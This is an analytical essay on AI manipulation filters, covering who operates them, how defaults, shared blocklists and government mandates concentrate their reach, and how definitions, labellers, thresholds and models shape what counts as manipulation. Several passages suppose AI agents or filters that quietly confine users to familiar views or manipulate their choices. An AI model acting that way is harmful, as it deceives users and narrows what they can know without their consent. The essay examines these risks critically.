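# Who controls the filter: AI protection against manipulation as a source of power over belief

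## What a persuasion filter is and why its operator might gain power

A persuasion filter is software that inspects content before or as a person sees it, and blocks, demotes, labels or rewrites what it classifies as manipulative. It descends from the spam filter and the antivirus program, which look for junk and hostile code. Phone makers already ship a narrow version that targets scams. Between December 2025 and June 2026, several writers and research groups described much broader filters that would monitor a person's messages, feeds and reading for many kinds of manipulation.

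A filter's operator is the person, firm or agency that can change its rules, model or lists. If most of a population reads through the same filter, its operator may hold epistemic power, the ability to change what other people believe by controlling the information that reaches them. The operator can have this power without lying or breaking a promise, and without the filter malfunctioning.

### What goes in, what comes out, and where the filter sits

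A filter may take in a message, the audio of a call, the text of a web page or the posts queued for a feed. It usually also has some information about the sender, and sometimes a lot about the recipient. A simple design first checks the sender against a blocklist, which is a list of senders, addresses or sites to refuse, often shared by many services. A model then scores how manipulative whatever passes looks, and the filter acts if the score exceeds a set value, called the threshold.

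Suppose a charity writes that children will die this winter unless people give. The model scores the message 0.8 out of 1 for manipulation because it appeals to fear and guilt. The filter would deliver the message if its threshold were 0.9 but block it if the threshold were 0.7. If the charity's claim is true, most people would call blocking it a false positive, meaning legitimate content that the filter treats as manipulative. Manipulation here means influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, as opposed to open argument. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) draws a similar contrast with "rational persuasion" and adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice, a disagreement that a single score of 0.8 hides.

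The possible actions differ in how much they let the reader check. A label leaves the content in place with a warning beside it, and a delay holds it back for a time. Demotion moves it down the feed, where fewer people will see it, and blocking removes it. Rewriting keeps the message but changes its wording, perhaps to make it less alarming, while a summary replaces the original for anyone who doesn't open it. Labels are the easiest to defend, but they may have little effect. Bengio and colleagues report that marking content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and that warning labels on AI-made videos raised the share people identified correctly only from 10.7% to 21.6%. Those labels state where content came from, not whether it manipulates, so they are only loose evidence of how well manipulation warnings would work. Still, an operator who finds that warnings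 fail has a reason to use actions that readers cannot easily see.

Where a filter runs matters as much as what it does. A filter on a phone can read texts and listen to calls, and one in a browser can mark up any page the user opens. A mail service can stop a message before it reaches the inbox, and a social media platform can reorder all its users' feeds at once. A personal assistant might cover all of these for one person. Users can also choose middleware, which is independent filtering or ranking software that runs on top of a platform. A technically able user can run a filter on their own.

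### Why people want one

The case for such software rests largely on experiments in which a conversation with an AI system changes what people think. Bengio and colleagues list a 2025 study of 76,977 people in which AI systems moved opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points, and an earlier one in which three exchanges cut belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, with the effect still present two months later. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), seven leading models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts, including 56 elite debaters who picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems still moved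 opinion 4.6 points further. People also act on what they hear, at least when acting takes little effort. In one study in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations averaging about seven minutes raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 points. An unaided reader looks outmatched by persuasion this effective, and another machine is the obvious source of help.

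### The proposals

Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, has published some of the most detailed designs. Its *Design Sketches* (2025), on tools for working out what to trust, includes a "rhetoric highlighting" layer that would run wherever people read. The software would break a text into its explicit and implied claims, fetch the passages it cites, and run classifiers to detect faults such as loaded language, selective quotation and buried assumptions. It would then choose which faults to underline, with a one-line explanation for each. It would leave the text in place, and readers could switch off whole categories of flag.

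The cost of this design is a reason to share assessments among readers. Forethought supposes a reader who gets through 30 pages an hour at 20 sentences a page, with five model calls of 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text AI firms charge for) for each sentence. That makes 3 million tokens an hour, which would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Few people would pay that for everything they read. Assessing an article once for thousands of readers makes the cost per reader trivial, but then they all receive the same assessment.

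A second tool, "reliability tracking", would rate speakers rather than sentences. It would collect public figures' past statements, check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against events and promises against actions, and attach a warning to figures with bad records. Users could inspect and adjust the method. For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users name the sources they trust, which would make the scores more acceptable to each user but less of a common standard.

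Forethought says these tools do the most good when they reach many people, but most people will not look for them. One solution is an "epistemic guardian angel" that protects people from manipulative information and sells to much the same market as antivirus software. Another is to build the tools into platforms and browsers that people already use. Manipulation is harder to identify than malware, however, because voters may never agree on whether a slogan is manipulative, while engineers can usually agree on whether a program steals passwords. Forethought acknowledges that related technologies could make matters much worse and leaves the risks for a later article.

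Forethought's *Design Sketches* (January 2026) describes a more personal guardian angel, an always-on assistant that works across mail, chat, documents and phone. It mostly watches what the user is about to do, checking recent keystrokes, recipients and how busy the calendar is for risks and for signs of tiredness or hurry. Its response ranges from nothing, through a faint visual cue or a question, to an explicit warning or, if the user has allowed it, a notice to a trusted outsider. Forethought wants such tools to leave people freer, and warns of similar tools, "fallen angels", that constrain or manipulate their choices. An angel and a fallen angel could run on the same code with different settings, so it matters who controls the settings.

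*Guardian Angels*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2025) begun in December 2025 and revised until June 2026, makes the broadest screening proposal. Gwern describes a great-aunt who, after too many phone scams, stopped trusting herself with calls and let her daughter screen them all, and asks why anyone should expect to do better once AI systems write the scams. Gwern proposes training a model on one person's emails, chats and writings until it emulates that person's values, then having it screen "all messages for advanced attacks", including networks of fake media that back each other up. Under a principle Gwern calls mental sovereignty, the system may not guide its user in any way that does not derive from the user.

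The plan still has an operator. Gwern thinks few people will ever want to run their own servers, and so expects a startup to host the models on tamper-proof cloud machines. Its first customers would be those who can pay over $1,000 a month, and its voting shares would be weighted heavily towards the founders. Encryption would keep outsiders from reading the data, and users could check which software their machine was running. But neither protection would let users detect a slant already present in the underlying model, which the company picks and periodically upgrades.

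*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes AI agents that could act as "attention guardians" by clearing away clickbait and as an "epistemic backstop" by flagging fallacies in political speech. It is more explicit than the other proposals about the risks to recipients. An agent might decide that some information is too complex or distressing for its user and confine them to familiar views. If most people relied on similar agents built on proprietary data, public debate could narrow, and some parties could gain outsized influence over what the public discusses.

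### What phones already do

Most of this is still only proposed. Forethought says that early versions of the assessment technology exist but that nobody has yet built them into a seamless reading experience, and Gwern knows of no company selling an acceptable guardian angel. Scam detection, however, is already in use. Google says in *Staying One Step Ahead* that Android's defences together block or flag over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. One of them, Scam Detection, listens for speech patterns common in fraud and warns the user during the call. It works on Google's Pixel phones in 12 countries and has begun to reach Samsung's. A companion feature checks texts in more than 20 countries.

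The newer versions do more than spot bad links. On some recent phones, a Gemini model looks for fake job offers and false romances that build up slowly through messages that may each look harmless on their own. Google describes these schemes as relying on gradual manipulation. In that sense, a mass-market product already makes the judgement that a persuasion filter would have to make, though only about scams, where almost everyone agrees on who is in the wrong.

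Google's Scam Detection has considerable safeguards. Call detection is off by default because call audio is fleeting, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, and it ignores calls with the user's contacts. The analysis runs on the phone, and the audio stays there. Google's *Use Scam Detection*, a help page, warns that the feature is not 100% accurate. Text detection is on by default, according to the technology site PhoneArena, in an app that The Stack, another technology site, describes as the default for texting on most Android phones. Running the model on the device keeps conversations private, but Google still supplies the model, so local processing does not settle who defines a scam.

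### Three meanings of "aligned"

An aligned filter reliably does what it should. But the standard can come from the user, the operator or a published rule, and people who call a filter aligned often don't say which. Suppose a city of a million people is voting on a new tram line. Opponents circulate a message saying that the tram will kill the high street, and the filter's model scores it 0.75 for fear-mongering.

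Suppose first that the filter does what its users ask. Half the city has asked it to remove scaremongering, so those half a million people never see the message. Each of them got the service they requested, but none of them defined scaremongering. The definition applied to all of them came from the model, which the operator trained.

Suppose instead that the operator controls the filter and sets it to remove anything that scores above 0.8. The message gets through. A week before the vote, the operator lowers the threshold to 0.7, perhaps in good faith after complaints about alarming posts, and the filter, still working correctly, removes the message.

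Publishing a filter's rule lets anyone read it, but the rule can still favor one side. Suppose that, during a vote on a tram plan, a filter demotes appeals to fear that cite no evidence. Supporters can cite the consultants' forecast, while opponents are predicting a loss and have little to cite, so the rule demotes the opponents' messages even when it is applied evenly. Whoever drafted the rule, interprets "evidence" and can amend the text has influenced the vote, whether or not they had trams in mind.

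Loyalty to the user is also hard to define. Bengio and colleagues point out that training a model to serve people's autonomy or wellbeing means choosing between what they want in the moment and what they say they want after reflection. Forethought wants its guardian angel to favour the reflective preferences. That may well be the better choice, but the operator normally has to build in a theory of what users would endorse on reflection.

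### The threat as a chain

The worry about operators depends on five premises.

1. **Wide use.** A large share of a population receives its messages, feeds or news through one filter, or through several that share a model or a blocklist.
2. **Discretion.** The operator has real choices to make about what counts as manipulation.
3. **Effect on belief.** Those choices change what people come to think.
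4. **Capture or mission creep.** Capture means that an outside or commercial interest gains control of decisions that ought to serve the filter's users. Mission creep means that the filter's targets grow beyond the harm that justified it.
5. **Weak exit.** Users do not notice the change, or cannot leave without losing too much.

If the first three premises are all true, the operator has power, even if it has no wish to use it. The fourth premise concerns misuse, and the fifth concerns how long misuse can last. Someone who trusts the present operator completely can reject the fourth premise but should still care about the others, because someone else may later control the filter.

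Much of the operator's power would come from how widely the filter is used. Suppose a filter led 1% of its users to switch sides in a two-way vote, all in the same direction. The margin would move by 0.1 percentage points if 5% of voters used the filter, and by 1.6 points if 80% did, which is enough to decide a close election.

The persuasion experiments give only indirect support to the third premise, because they measure what happens when an AI system adds arguments, whereas a filter mostly removes them. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that exposure to several competing views could limit the pull of any one of them. Both points apply to a filter, which controls what people see and can leave them with fewer competing views. Suspicion may also protect people less well against a filter than against a chatbot, because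 a filter that silently drops a message makes no argument for them to distrust. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 participants, found that ChatGPT was worse at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

Capture can come from the operator's own advertisers or owners, or from a state. Governments can sometimes do it without a law or legal order through jawboning, which is informal pressure on a private company to change what it carries. Mission creep can happen without outside pressure, through a series of reasonable-sounding additions to the list of harms, and China's anti-fraud apps are a warning of where that can lead. A user who dislikes a label can turn labels off, but a user who never learns that a message existed has no such prompt to leave. Competition from middleware or rival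 filters therefore restrains an operator only if somebody can compare what each of them lets through.

### The counterclaim: no filter, and the best persuader wins

Defenders of filters can reply that people without one are still open to influence by whoever owns the most persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues write that campaigns, lobbying firms and fundraisers with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have stronger cases or more talented human advocates. Training people to match the AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were not significantly more persuasive than before, and none of the study's 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the estimate for AI. It may well be better for a known operator, subject to some country's law, to have power over people's beliefs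 than for an anonymous persuader abroad to have it.

This is a strong argument for filters, but it has some weak points. The experiments paid people for their attention, and Bengio and colleagues find limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world or works better there than manipulation by humans. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all. If so, deciding which arguments reach people is a bigger advantage than having the best arguments, and the operator of a dominant filter would make that decision.

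A filter against manipulation may also fail to stop what the experiments measured. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade by providing information, and its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Presenting many facts is not obviously manipulation, at least when the facts are true. A filter that removed only deception would let much of this through, and one broad enough to stop it would limit how much argument people receive. Limiting the length and speed of automated messages might achieve more and leave the operator far less to decide. However, the study did not test this as a defence, and the AI would still be as persuasive as a very good debater.

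A filter that can recognise the best persuader's work probably needs a model of similar ability, and few companies have one. Gwern relies on regular upgrades to keep guardian angels level with attackers, which makes them dependent on whoever builds the strongest models. The same firm could end up owning both the best persuader and the filter against it, in which case filtering would not shift power to anyone else. The counterclaim is a good argument for people having filters, but not for everyone sharing the same one.

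## How one filter comes to stand between most people and their information

One filter can come to cover most of a population without anyone deciding that it should. Device makers turn it on by default, buyers leave the settings alone, and competitors copy a filter list that already works. Much of this happened with web browsing and email years ago.

### Defaults and bundling

*Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024) reports that Google Search has been the default search engine in Google's Chrome browser since its launch, and that most users never change such settings. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on why people stay with Google. Making users choose a search engine barely raised the share of Microsoft's Bing. But when the researchers changed Google users' default to Bing, many never changed it back, which suggests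 that they weren't paying much attention. People use a search engine all day and can see its results. They will probably pay even less attention to a filter, which operates mostly out of sight.

Apple's text filter is on by default in Brazil and India, where it may sort messages from unknown senders into transactions and promotions, according to Apple's *Text Message Filtering & Privacy* (2025). The sorting happens on the phone, and users can turn it off. Anyone who prefers another company's filter has to install it and let that company read the full text of messages from unknown senders, including bank codes. Apple is right to warn people about this, but the warning also favours its own filter.

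When a filter is bundled into other products, people can end up relying on it without having chosen it. Google checks links in Chrome, Search, Gmail and its advertising system against Safe Browsing, its list of dangerous sites. The same list covers web pages that open inside other Android apps, according to the documentation for Chromium, the open-source project Chrome is built on. So someone who has stopped using Chrome may still depend on Google's list whenever a link opens inside an app.

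### One list behind rival browsers

Google launched Safe Browsing in 2005 to counter phishing, the use of fake pages to steal passwords and other personal data. In *Making the world's information safely accessible*, Google says the service reaches over five billion devices and half the world's online population. Firefox and Safari have used its list of unsafe sites for many years (Google, 2017), as have apps such as Snapchat. *PhishLang* (2024), a phishing-detection paper, estimates that Safe Browsing and SmartScreen, Microsoft's equivalent for Edge, together cover nearly 95% of internet users. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because Edge has too few users to account for the difference. Under either estimate, a user who switches from Chrome to Firefox still relies on the same list.

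Chrome used to compare each address with a copy of the list stored on the device, which it updated every 30 to 60 minutes. By 2024 most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes, according to Google (2024), so Chrome began to ask a server instead. A lookup now runs roughly like this:

1. The browser puts the address into a standard form and computes hashes, which are fixed-length codes, for the page and for the wider parts of the site that contain it.
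2. It looks for these hashes in a stored list of sites that Google considers probably harmless. If it finds a match, it checks only the threat lists on the device.
3. If it finds no match there or among its recent answers, it encrypts the first four bytes of each hash and sends them to Google through a relay. Another company, Fastly, runs the relay, which removes the user's internet address.
4. Google returns the full hashes of any known threats that begin with those bytes.
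5. The browser compares them with its own full hashes and shows a warning if one matches. If the server repeatedly fails to answer, the browser goes back to its local list for a while.

Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion different values, far fewer than the number of possible web addresses, so one value alone doesn't tell Google which page somebody is opening. This protects privacy well, but it doesn't limit what Google can put on the list. Google calls the new method "check-by-default" and the older one "allow-by-default". Obscure sites now have to pass a live check that well-known sites skip. A persuasion filter with the same design would put a new or little-known publisher through a check that an established newspaper avoids.

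A mistake on such a list affects everyone who relies on it. On 31 January 2009, someone at Google who was updating an earlier list of harmful sites by hand added a single slash, which appears in every web address. As a result, all of Google's search results carried a warning for about 40 minutes that the site might harm the user's computer (Martin, 2009, *Google confesses to human error*).

A much smaller mistake took longer to fix. In October 2025 browsers began showing a full-page danger warning on every site under immich.cloud, which belongs to the makers of Immich, free software for storing photos on one's own server. Rasmussen (2025), in *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous*, traced the problem to a few test pages that Google had classed as deceptive, which was apparently enough to get the whole domain flagged. The team waited some days for the warning to go away, then found that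 it needed a Google account to request a review. Google cleared the domain a day or two after the request, but flagged it again as soon as the team put up a new test page. The team decided to move its test pages to a separate domain.

Google could hardly miss the 2009 error, because everyone who searched saw it. The Immich error affected few people, and they had to discover it, learn how the system worked and make their case. A slanted persuasion filter would mostly make errors like the Immich one, harming particular publishers without anyone else noticing.

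### Why large filters get better and cheaper

A filter with more users receives reports of a new attack sooner. Suppose a scam message goes out to a million people over an hour, one recipient in a thousand reports it, and a filter needs 20 reports before it acts. A filter that covers 80% of recipients gets 20 reports in a minute and a half, while one that covers 2% needs the full hour, and by then the last message has gone out. Google uses this advantage in Enhanced Safe Browsing. People who turn it on share extra data about risky events, which Google uses to improve detection for everyone.

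In the 2025 version of their search study, Allcott and colleagues used Microsoft's search logs to estimate what would happen if Google shared its query and click records with Microsoft. They found that sharing might have only a limited effect on market shares, which gives some reason to doubt how much data matters. Fraud detection probably depends more on fresh reports than search does, because so many fraudulent sites vanish within minutes. Reports of manipulation are less useful than reports of fraud, because someone who reports a campaign leaflet may just dislike the candidate. The operator would learn from a million such reports what its users dislike, but might get little better at detecting manipulation.

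Cost more clearly favours large operators. Forethought estimates that a good model could assess a social media post and write a note of context for roughly 1 to 10 cents, and that reviewing one public figure's record might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. A person who read 200 posts a day would pay $2 to $20 a day to check them all. If 10,000 people read the same posts and shared the checks, each would pay at most a fifth of a cent a day. The operator with the largest audience can therefore give its filter away, as Google does with Safe Browsing for non-commercial use, and smaller competitors then have to offer theirs free too.

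This pressure is weaker for narrow tasks. The detector in *PhishLang* runs entirely on the user's device, using a language model small enough for a phone. Someone must still train and update such a model, but the cost of checking each page largely disappears. It is much less certain that a small model could judge political rhetoric well.

### Shared lists and the power to refuse mail

The publisher of a list can gain this kind of power without making phones or browsers or running a mail service. Email administrators began sharing lists of spammers in the 1990s. EmailCloud's *1997*, a short history of these lists, credits an early community list, the MAPS RBL, with inspiring many others. Steve Linford founded Spamhaus, now the best known of the publishers, as a non-profit company in London in 1998. Spamhaus released its first blocklist in 2001. According to its *Protecting users since 1998*,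 that list now protects billions of mailboxes.

When a message arrives, the receiving mail server checks whether the sender's internet address is on the Spamhaus list, and the server's administrator decides whether to reject or tag mail from listed senders. Spamhaus blocks no mail itself, so its power depends on how many administrators have set their servers to follow its advice automatically. A sender it lists can lose contact with a large part of the world without any decision by a court or government. EmailCloud reports that Spamhaus sold data feeds to large providers and let small ones use its lists for free, which helped the lists spread.

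The lists also grew to cover people who had done nothing wrong. In 2007 Spamhaus introduced the Policy Blocklist, which contains addresses that Spamhaus or the network's owner thinks should not send mail directly, including those that internet providers assign to homes. By 2014 the list covered about a billion addresses, many of them submitted by the providers themselves, according to Spamhaus (2014). The policy had a good reason, since infected home computers were sending enormous amounts of spam. But someone who ran a legitimate mail server at home could now expect other servers to refuse their mail, and would have to send it through a larger company. A private organisation and the network owners had in effect made a rule about who could run a mail server.

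Spammers fought back by changing hosts and by attacking Spamhaus. Many moved to cloud hosting, where internet addresses are temporary and many customers share them, which made lists of addresses less useful. Spamhaus began listing domain names as well in 2010. In 2013 attackers flooded it with over 300 gigabits of traffic a second, in what it describes as revenge, and it stayed online with the help of a specialist company. Criminals with money and no reputation to protect can respond in these ways, but a charity or local newspaper on a widely used list would mostly have to ask the publisher to remove it.

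Phishing lists spread in the same way. PhishTank and OpenPhish both supply several browsers and security tools, according to *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022). *PhishLang* reported all 26,000 sites that its detector had identified, although it estimated that up to 3%, or about 780, might be innocent. It justified the risk by the need for quick protection. PhishTank asks its community to verify reports and OpenPhish checks them before listing, so many of the errors may never have been published. Services that copy a list rely on such checks rather than doing their own.

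### One listing, many providers

In December 2008, after a complaint, the Internet Watch Foundation added Wikipedia's article on *Virgin Killer* to its list of web pages for internet providers to block. The foundation is a British body that works to reduce the availability of child abuse images, and the original cover of *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions, showed a naked girl. Kravets (2008) reported in *Censorship Group Removes Wikipedia Blacklisting* that providers blocked the article by routing Wikipedia traffic through proxy servers, which slowed the site badly and led Wikipedia to halt public edits. Wikipedia needed to tell its unregistered editors apart to stop vandals, and proxies make many readers look like one.

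The listing took effect on a Saturday, by Kravets's account, and the foundation withdrew it the following Tuesday. In a statement quoted by The Register (2008), the foundation said its efforts had had "the opposite effect" to the one it intended. According to MarkJ (2008), in *Internet Watch Foundation U-Turns on Wikipedia Block*, its appeals procedure had confirmed that the picture was potentially illegal, but it cited the picture's age and wide availability as reasons for removing the page from the list. The law firm Pinsent Masons argued in an editorial, *Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban*, that the withdrawal was the real mistake.

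Whether the wrong decision was the block or its reversal, nobody had meant to stop people in Britain from editing Wikipedia. Customers could choose among several internet providers, but this gave them little protection because the providers used the same blocklist. Wikipedia got the block reversed within days, as complaints came in from across the web, but most publishers could not count on that much help.

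### Adoption by decree

A government can try to put its software on every phone by ordering manufacturers to install it. On 28 November 2025 India's telecoms department told phone makers to put Sanchar Saathi, the state's anti-fraud app, on all new handsets within 90 days, and to try to add it through software updates to phones already on their way to buyers. The app had to be visible at first use, and its functions were not to be "disabled or restricted", according to *DoT issues directions for pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025), a press release from the Ministry of Communications. Reuters' *India orders smartphone makers to preload state-owned cyber safety app* (2025) reported that the department had sent the order privately to selected companies and that, under its terms, users could not disable the app.

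People use Sanchar Saathi to block stolen phones, report suspected fraud and disconnect mobile lines that someone else has opened in their name. It is not a persuasion filter, but a similar order could put one on phones just as easily, and an update could add filtering to an app already installed.

India's order to preload the state-owned security app Sanchar Saathi on smartphones lasted five days. Opposition parties and members of the public objected to it as an invasion of privacy, according to Bloomberg's *India Scraps Phone Security App Order After Public Backlash* (2025). Ellis-Petersen's *India revokes order to preload smartphones with state-owned security app* (2025) reported that Google and Apple, which had already clashed with the telecoms regulator over an anti-spam app, made clear they would not comply. The ministry's *Government removes mandatory pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi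 App* (2025) said instead that the app had become so popular that it no longer needed a mandate, citing 14 million downloads in total and 600,000 sign-ups in a single day. The ministry also insisted that users could remove the app at any time.

Fourteen million downloads would cover about 2% of India's 735 million smartphones, so the mandate would have greatly expanded the app's reach. The app continues without the mandate, and it helped recover 77,692 lost or stolen phones in July 2026, according to IANS's *Sanchar Saathi helps recover over 77,000 stolen handsets in July* (2026). In April 2026, India also dropped a plan to preinstall its national identity app, which phone makers had opposed, according to Dawn's *India drops proposal to mandate national ID app on smartphones after pushback* (2026). These defeats show that phone makers can stop a government from installing its software, because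 they control what comes on the phone. That control also lets them install their own filters.

India has had more success with the telephone network. Its operators are introducing a service that displays a caller's registered name, and the regulator wants it on unless the customer opts out, according to Republic World's *No More ‘Papa Truecaller’?*. The main private alternative is Truecaller, an app that identifies callers and warns of spam, using reports from its users. The Week's *TRAI is changing the rules can Truecaller adapt* (2026) reported that the regulator has now barred such apps from showing spam warnings on two series of numbers, one for banks and other financial institutions and one for registered telemarketers. The ban may prevent some harmful mistakes about banks. But many people consider telemarketing spam, and the rule stops the apps from labelling calls from the telemarketers'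 series that way, even for users who installed them for that purpose.

### Why people stay, and when they leave

Users can see a browser warning, but when a mail server rejects a message, the recipient learns nothing unless the sender, whom the server can notify, gets in touch some other way. Users seldom notice even the visible filters. According to *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* (Li and Bawa, 2024), Safe Browsing assesses over 10 billion addresses and files a day and shows over 3 million warnings. That is about one warning for every 3,300 checks, so a user has few occasions to ask who maintains the list.

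Users who discover a mistake still have good reason to keep using the filter. *PhishLang* describes tools such as Safe Browsing as generally accurate, with few false positives, and most people would be foolish to give up that protection over one wrongly blocked photo site. The same reasoning could benefit the operator of a persuasion filter. If the filter reliably stopped fraud, users might tolerate doubtful decisions about politics, especially if they could not turn off one function without the other.

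There is good evidence, however, that people can leave. Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to try Bing. These users came to think better of it, and many chose to keep using it. The researchers estimate that Bing's share would double if people had accurate beliefs, paid attention and could switch without effort. Truecaller has more than 350 million users in India, according to TechRepublic's *Truecaller Faces New Pressure in India as Growth Matures*, so a great many people will install a filter that did not come with the phone. Its downloads there fell by 16% in 2025, though perhaps only because most people who wanted it already had it.

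Users can also overrule a filter without leaving it. Visitors to Immich's sites could click through the warning, though Rasmussen thought few would find the small link. Apple stops treating a sender as unknown once the user has replied three times. People can also find a different list. DuckDuckGo built its own for its browser, according to its page on *Phishing and malware protection*. All of these options require the user to know that something is wrong or that something better exists. The Bing trial suggests that people are willing to switch once someone has shown them an alternative, so inattention may keep them in place more than any difficulty in leaving.

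### How much reach makes a gatekeeper

A filter's dominance is best measured by the share of the list or model that makes the decision. The usual measure is a service's market share, such as the 71.8% of queries by a panel of Americans that went to Google in *Market or Markets?* (2024). That measure can mislead when several products use one list. Chrome, Firefox and Safari compete in the browser market, but all three add to the reach of Safe Browsing.

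A better measure would be how much the operator can change. *An engine not a camera* (2024) measured how many clicks moved when a purpose-built browser extension rearranged results on Google and Bing. The equivalent for a filter is the fraction of intended recipients who would miss an item if the operator blocked it. Suppose a filter covers 80% of a city, 10% of its users override the block, and a quarter of the rest hear the message some other way. The operator can then keep the message from 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 54%, of the people it was meant for. If the filter covered 5% of the city, the figure would be about 3%.

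It would be reasonable to call a filter a gatekeeper if its operator can keep an item from more than half of the people the item was meant for. That threshold is lenient, because a much smaller share of the audience could decide a close election. Whether the filter is on by default should count heavily, because few people change defaults. If a filter is on by default for most of a population and hides what it removes, the operator should have to show that people can easily get the missing material elsewhere.

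Safe Browsing probably passes this test for the sites it flags, even though its warnings are visible. Sanchar Saathi falls far short. So does Apple's text filter in India, whether or not it is on by default, because iPhones make up only an estimated 4.5% of smartphones there. Truecaller is harder to judge. It has nearly half as many users in India as there are smartphones in the country, but they chose to install it, and they can still answer a call when they see a warning beside the caller's name.

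## How a filter decides what counts as manipulation

To act on a message, a filter needs a definition of manipulation, a model that can apply it, a score, a threshold and an action. Engineers tend to build these as one system, but each part involves at least one choice that engineers can't settle on technical grounds.

### From a definition to an action

Researchers give their detectors very broad definitions of manipulation. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) covers any language used to "influence, alter, or control" someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. An honest campaign speech nearly fits that definition. *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025) prompts a model to look for 14 propaganda techniques, including slogans, repetition, loaded language and "flag-waving" (appeals to national or group feeling).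 Most election leaflets use at least two of them. Qwen3Guard, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that screens text for harmful content, has an explicit category for "Politically Sensitive Topics". *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that this category accounted for 22.8% of what Qwen3Guard flagged among texts that simpler filters had passed.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) distinguishes whether a message uses a manipulative technique from whether using it was wrong. A model could become very good at detecting the use of fear in messages like the charity appeal described earlier. But deciding whether to block the appeal requires a view about which ways of influencing people are acceptable, and the filter will apply the operator's view.

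An operator can teach a model its definition of manipulation by paying people to label thousands of messages and training a classifier on the labels. The choice of labellers is partly political. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research in which labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. In another study, telling labellers which dialect a tweet was probably written in made them less likely to call it offensive. Two of the three people who wrote the review work for Tuteliq, an online safety company, but these results come from other researchers.

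*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the newer method, in which the operator gives a general language model the written rule and asks it whether content breaks the rule. The operator can then change the policy for every user by editing one sentence. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) warns that such models give priority to instructions from earlier layers of the prompt, so an operator who rents a model may find that its own rules apply only where they agree with the model maker's. One prompt in *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) has the model look for attempts to control, influence or exploit others and reply only yes or no, so a blocked sender would not learn the reason.

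According to *Case as Judge* (2026), minor edits to a policy's wording can change a filter's decisions about the same content. The paper proposes storing past cases with agreed labels and judging each new message by a vote among all stored cases that are similar enough to it. The operator then changes policy by relabelling cases, which is easier to inspect than a model's interpretation of a written policy, though somebody still has to choose the cases.

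In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) instructed models with rules and with examples, and tested both methods on posts from the social network Bluesky. The two methods were about equally accurate at their best, but examples cost roughly three times as much with the leading commercial models. Adding detailed rules to a bare list of categories roughly halved the share of posts flagged, probably because the details included exceptions. The models relied on only some of the rules they were given. When asked for the rules behind each decision, one model never cited half of the 177 rules. When two models disagreed about whether a post was rude, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. Even when a rule is published, the outcome therefore depends partly on which model applies it.

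Moderation systems can score the same hateful sentences very differently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated over 1.3 million sentences by inserting the names of 125 groups into the same templates, and ran them through seven systems. Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored 0.94 on average with the French company Mistral's moderation service and 0.42 with OpenAI's. For hateful sentences about Christians, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 across the systems. Mistral's service appeared to flag anything above 0.629 and OpenAI's anything above 0.40. Fasching and Lelkes inferred these thresholds from the results because the companies' documentation contained little information about them.

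If a score were a true probability, there would be a simple formula for the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a message is manipulative, *M* the harm of delivering a manipulative message and *W* the harm of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking does less harm on average than delivering when

(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *M*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

An operator who considers a wrong block four times as bad as a missed manipulation should set the threshold at 0.8. In the tram vote described earlier, the operator lowered it from 0.8 to 0.7, which is the right setting for someone who considers a wrong block only 2.3 times as bad. Estimating the probability that a message is manipulative is a technical problem, but how bad a wrong block is compared with a missed manipulation depends on how much a person minds silencing people, and voters disagree about that.

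The operator also chooses what the filter does with messages that score above the threshold, and might have it label messages at 0.5 and block them at 0.9. A filter that rewrote a message to remove the pressure might also remove the author's dialect. All six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) favored standard English when continuing text written in African American English.

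### Small error rates and rare manipulation

Suppose a filter blocks 95% of manipulative messages and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. If 10,000 messages arrive and 1% are manipulative, it blocks 95 manipulative messages and 99 legitimate ones, so just over half of its blocks are wrong. If 10% are manipulative, it blocks 950 manipulative messages and 90 legitimate ones, so only about 9% of its blocks are wrong.

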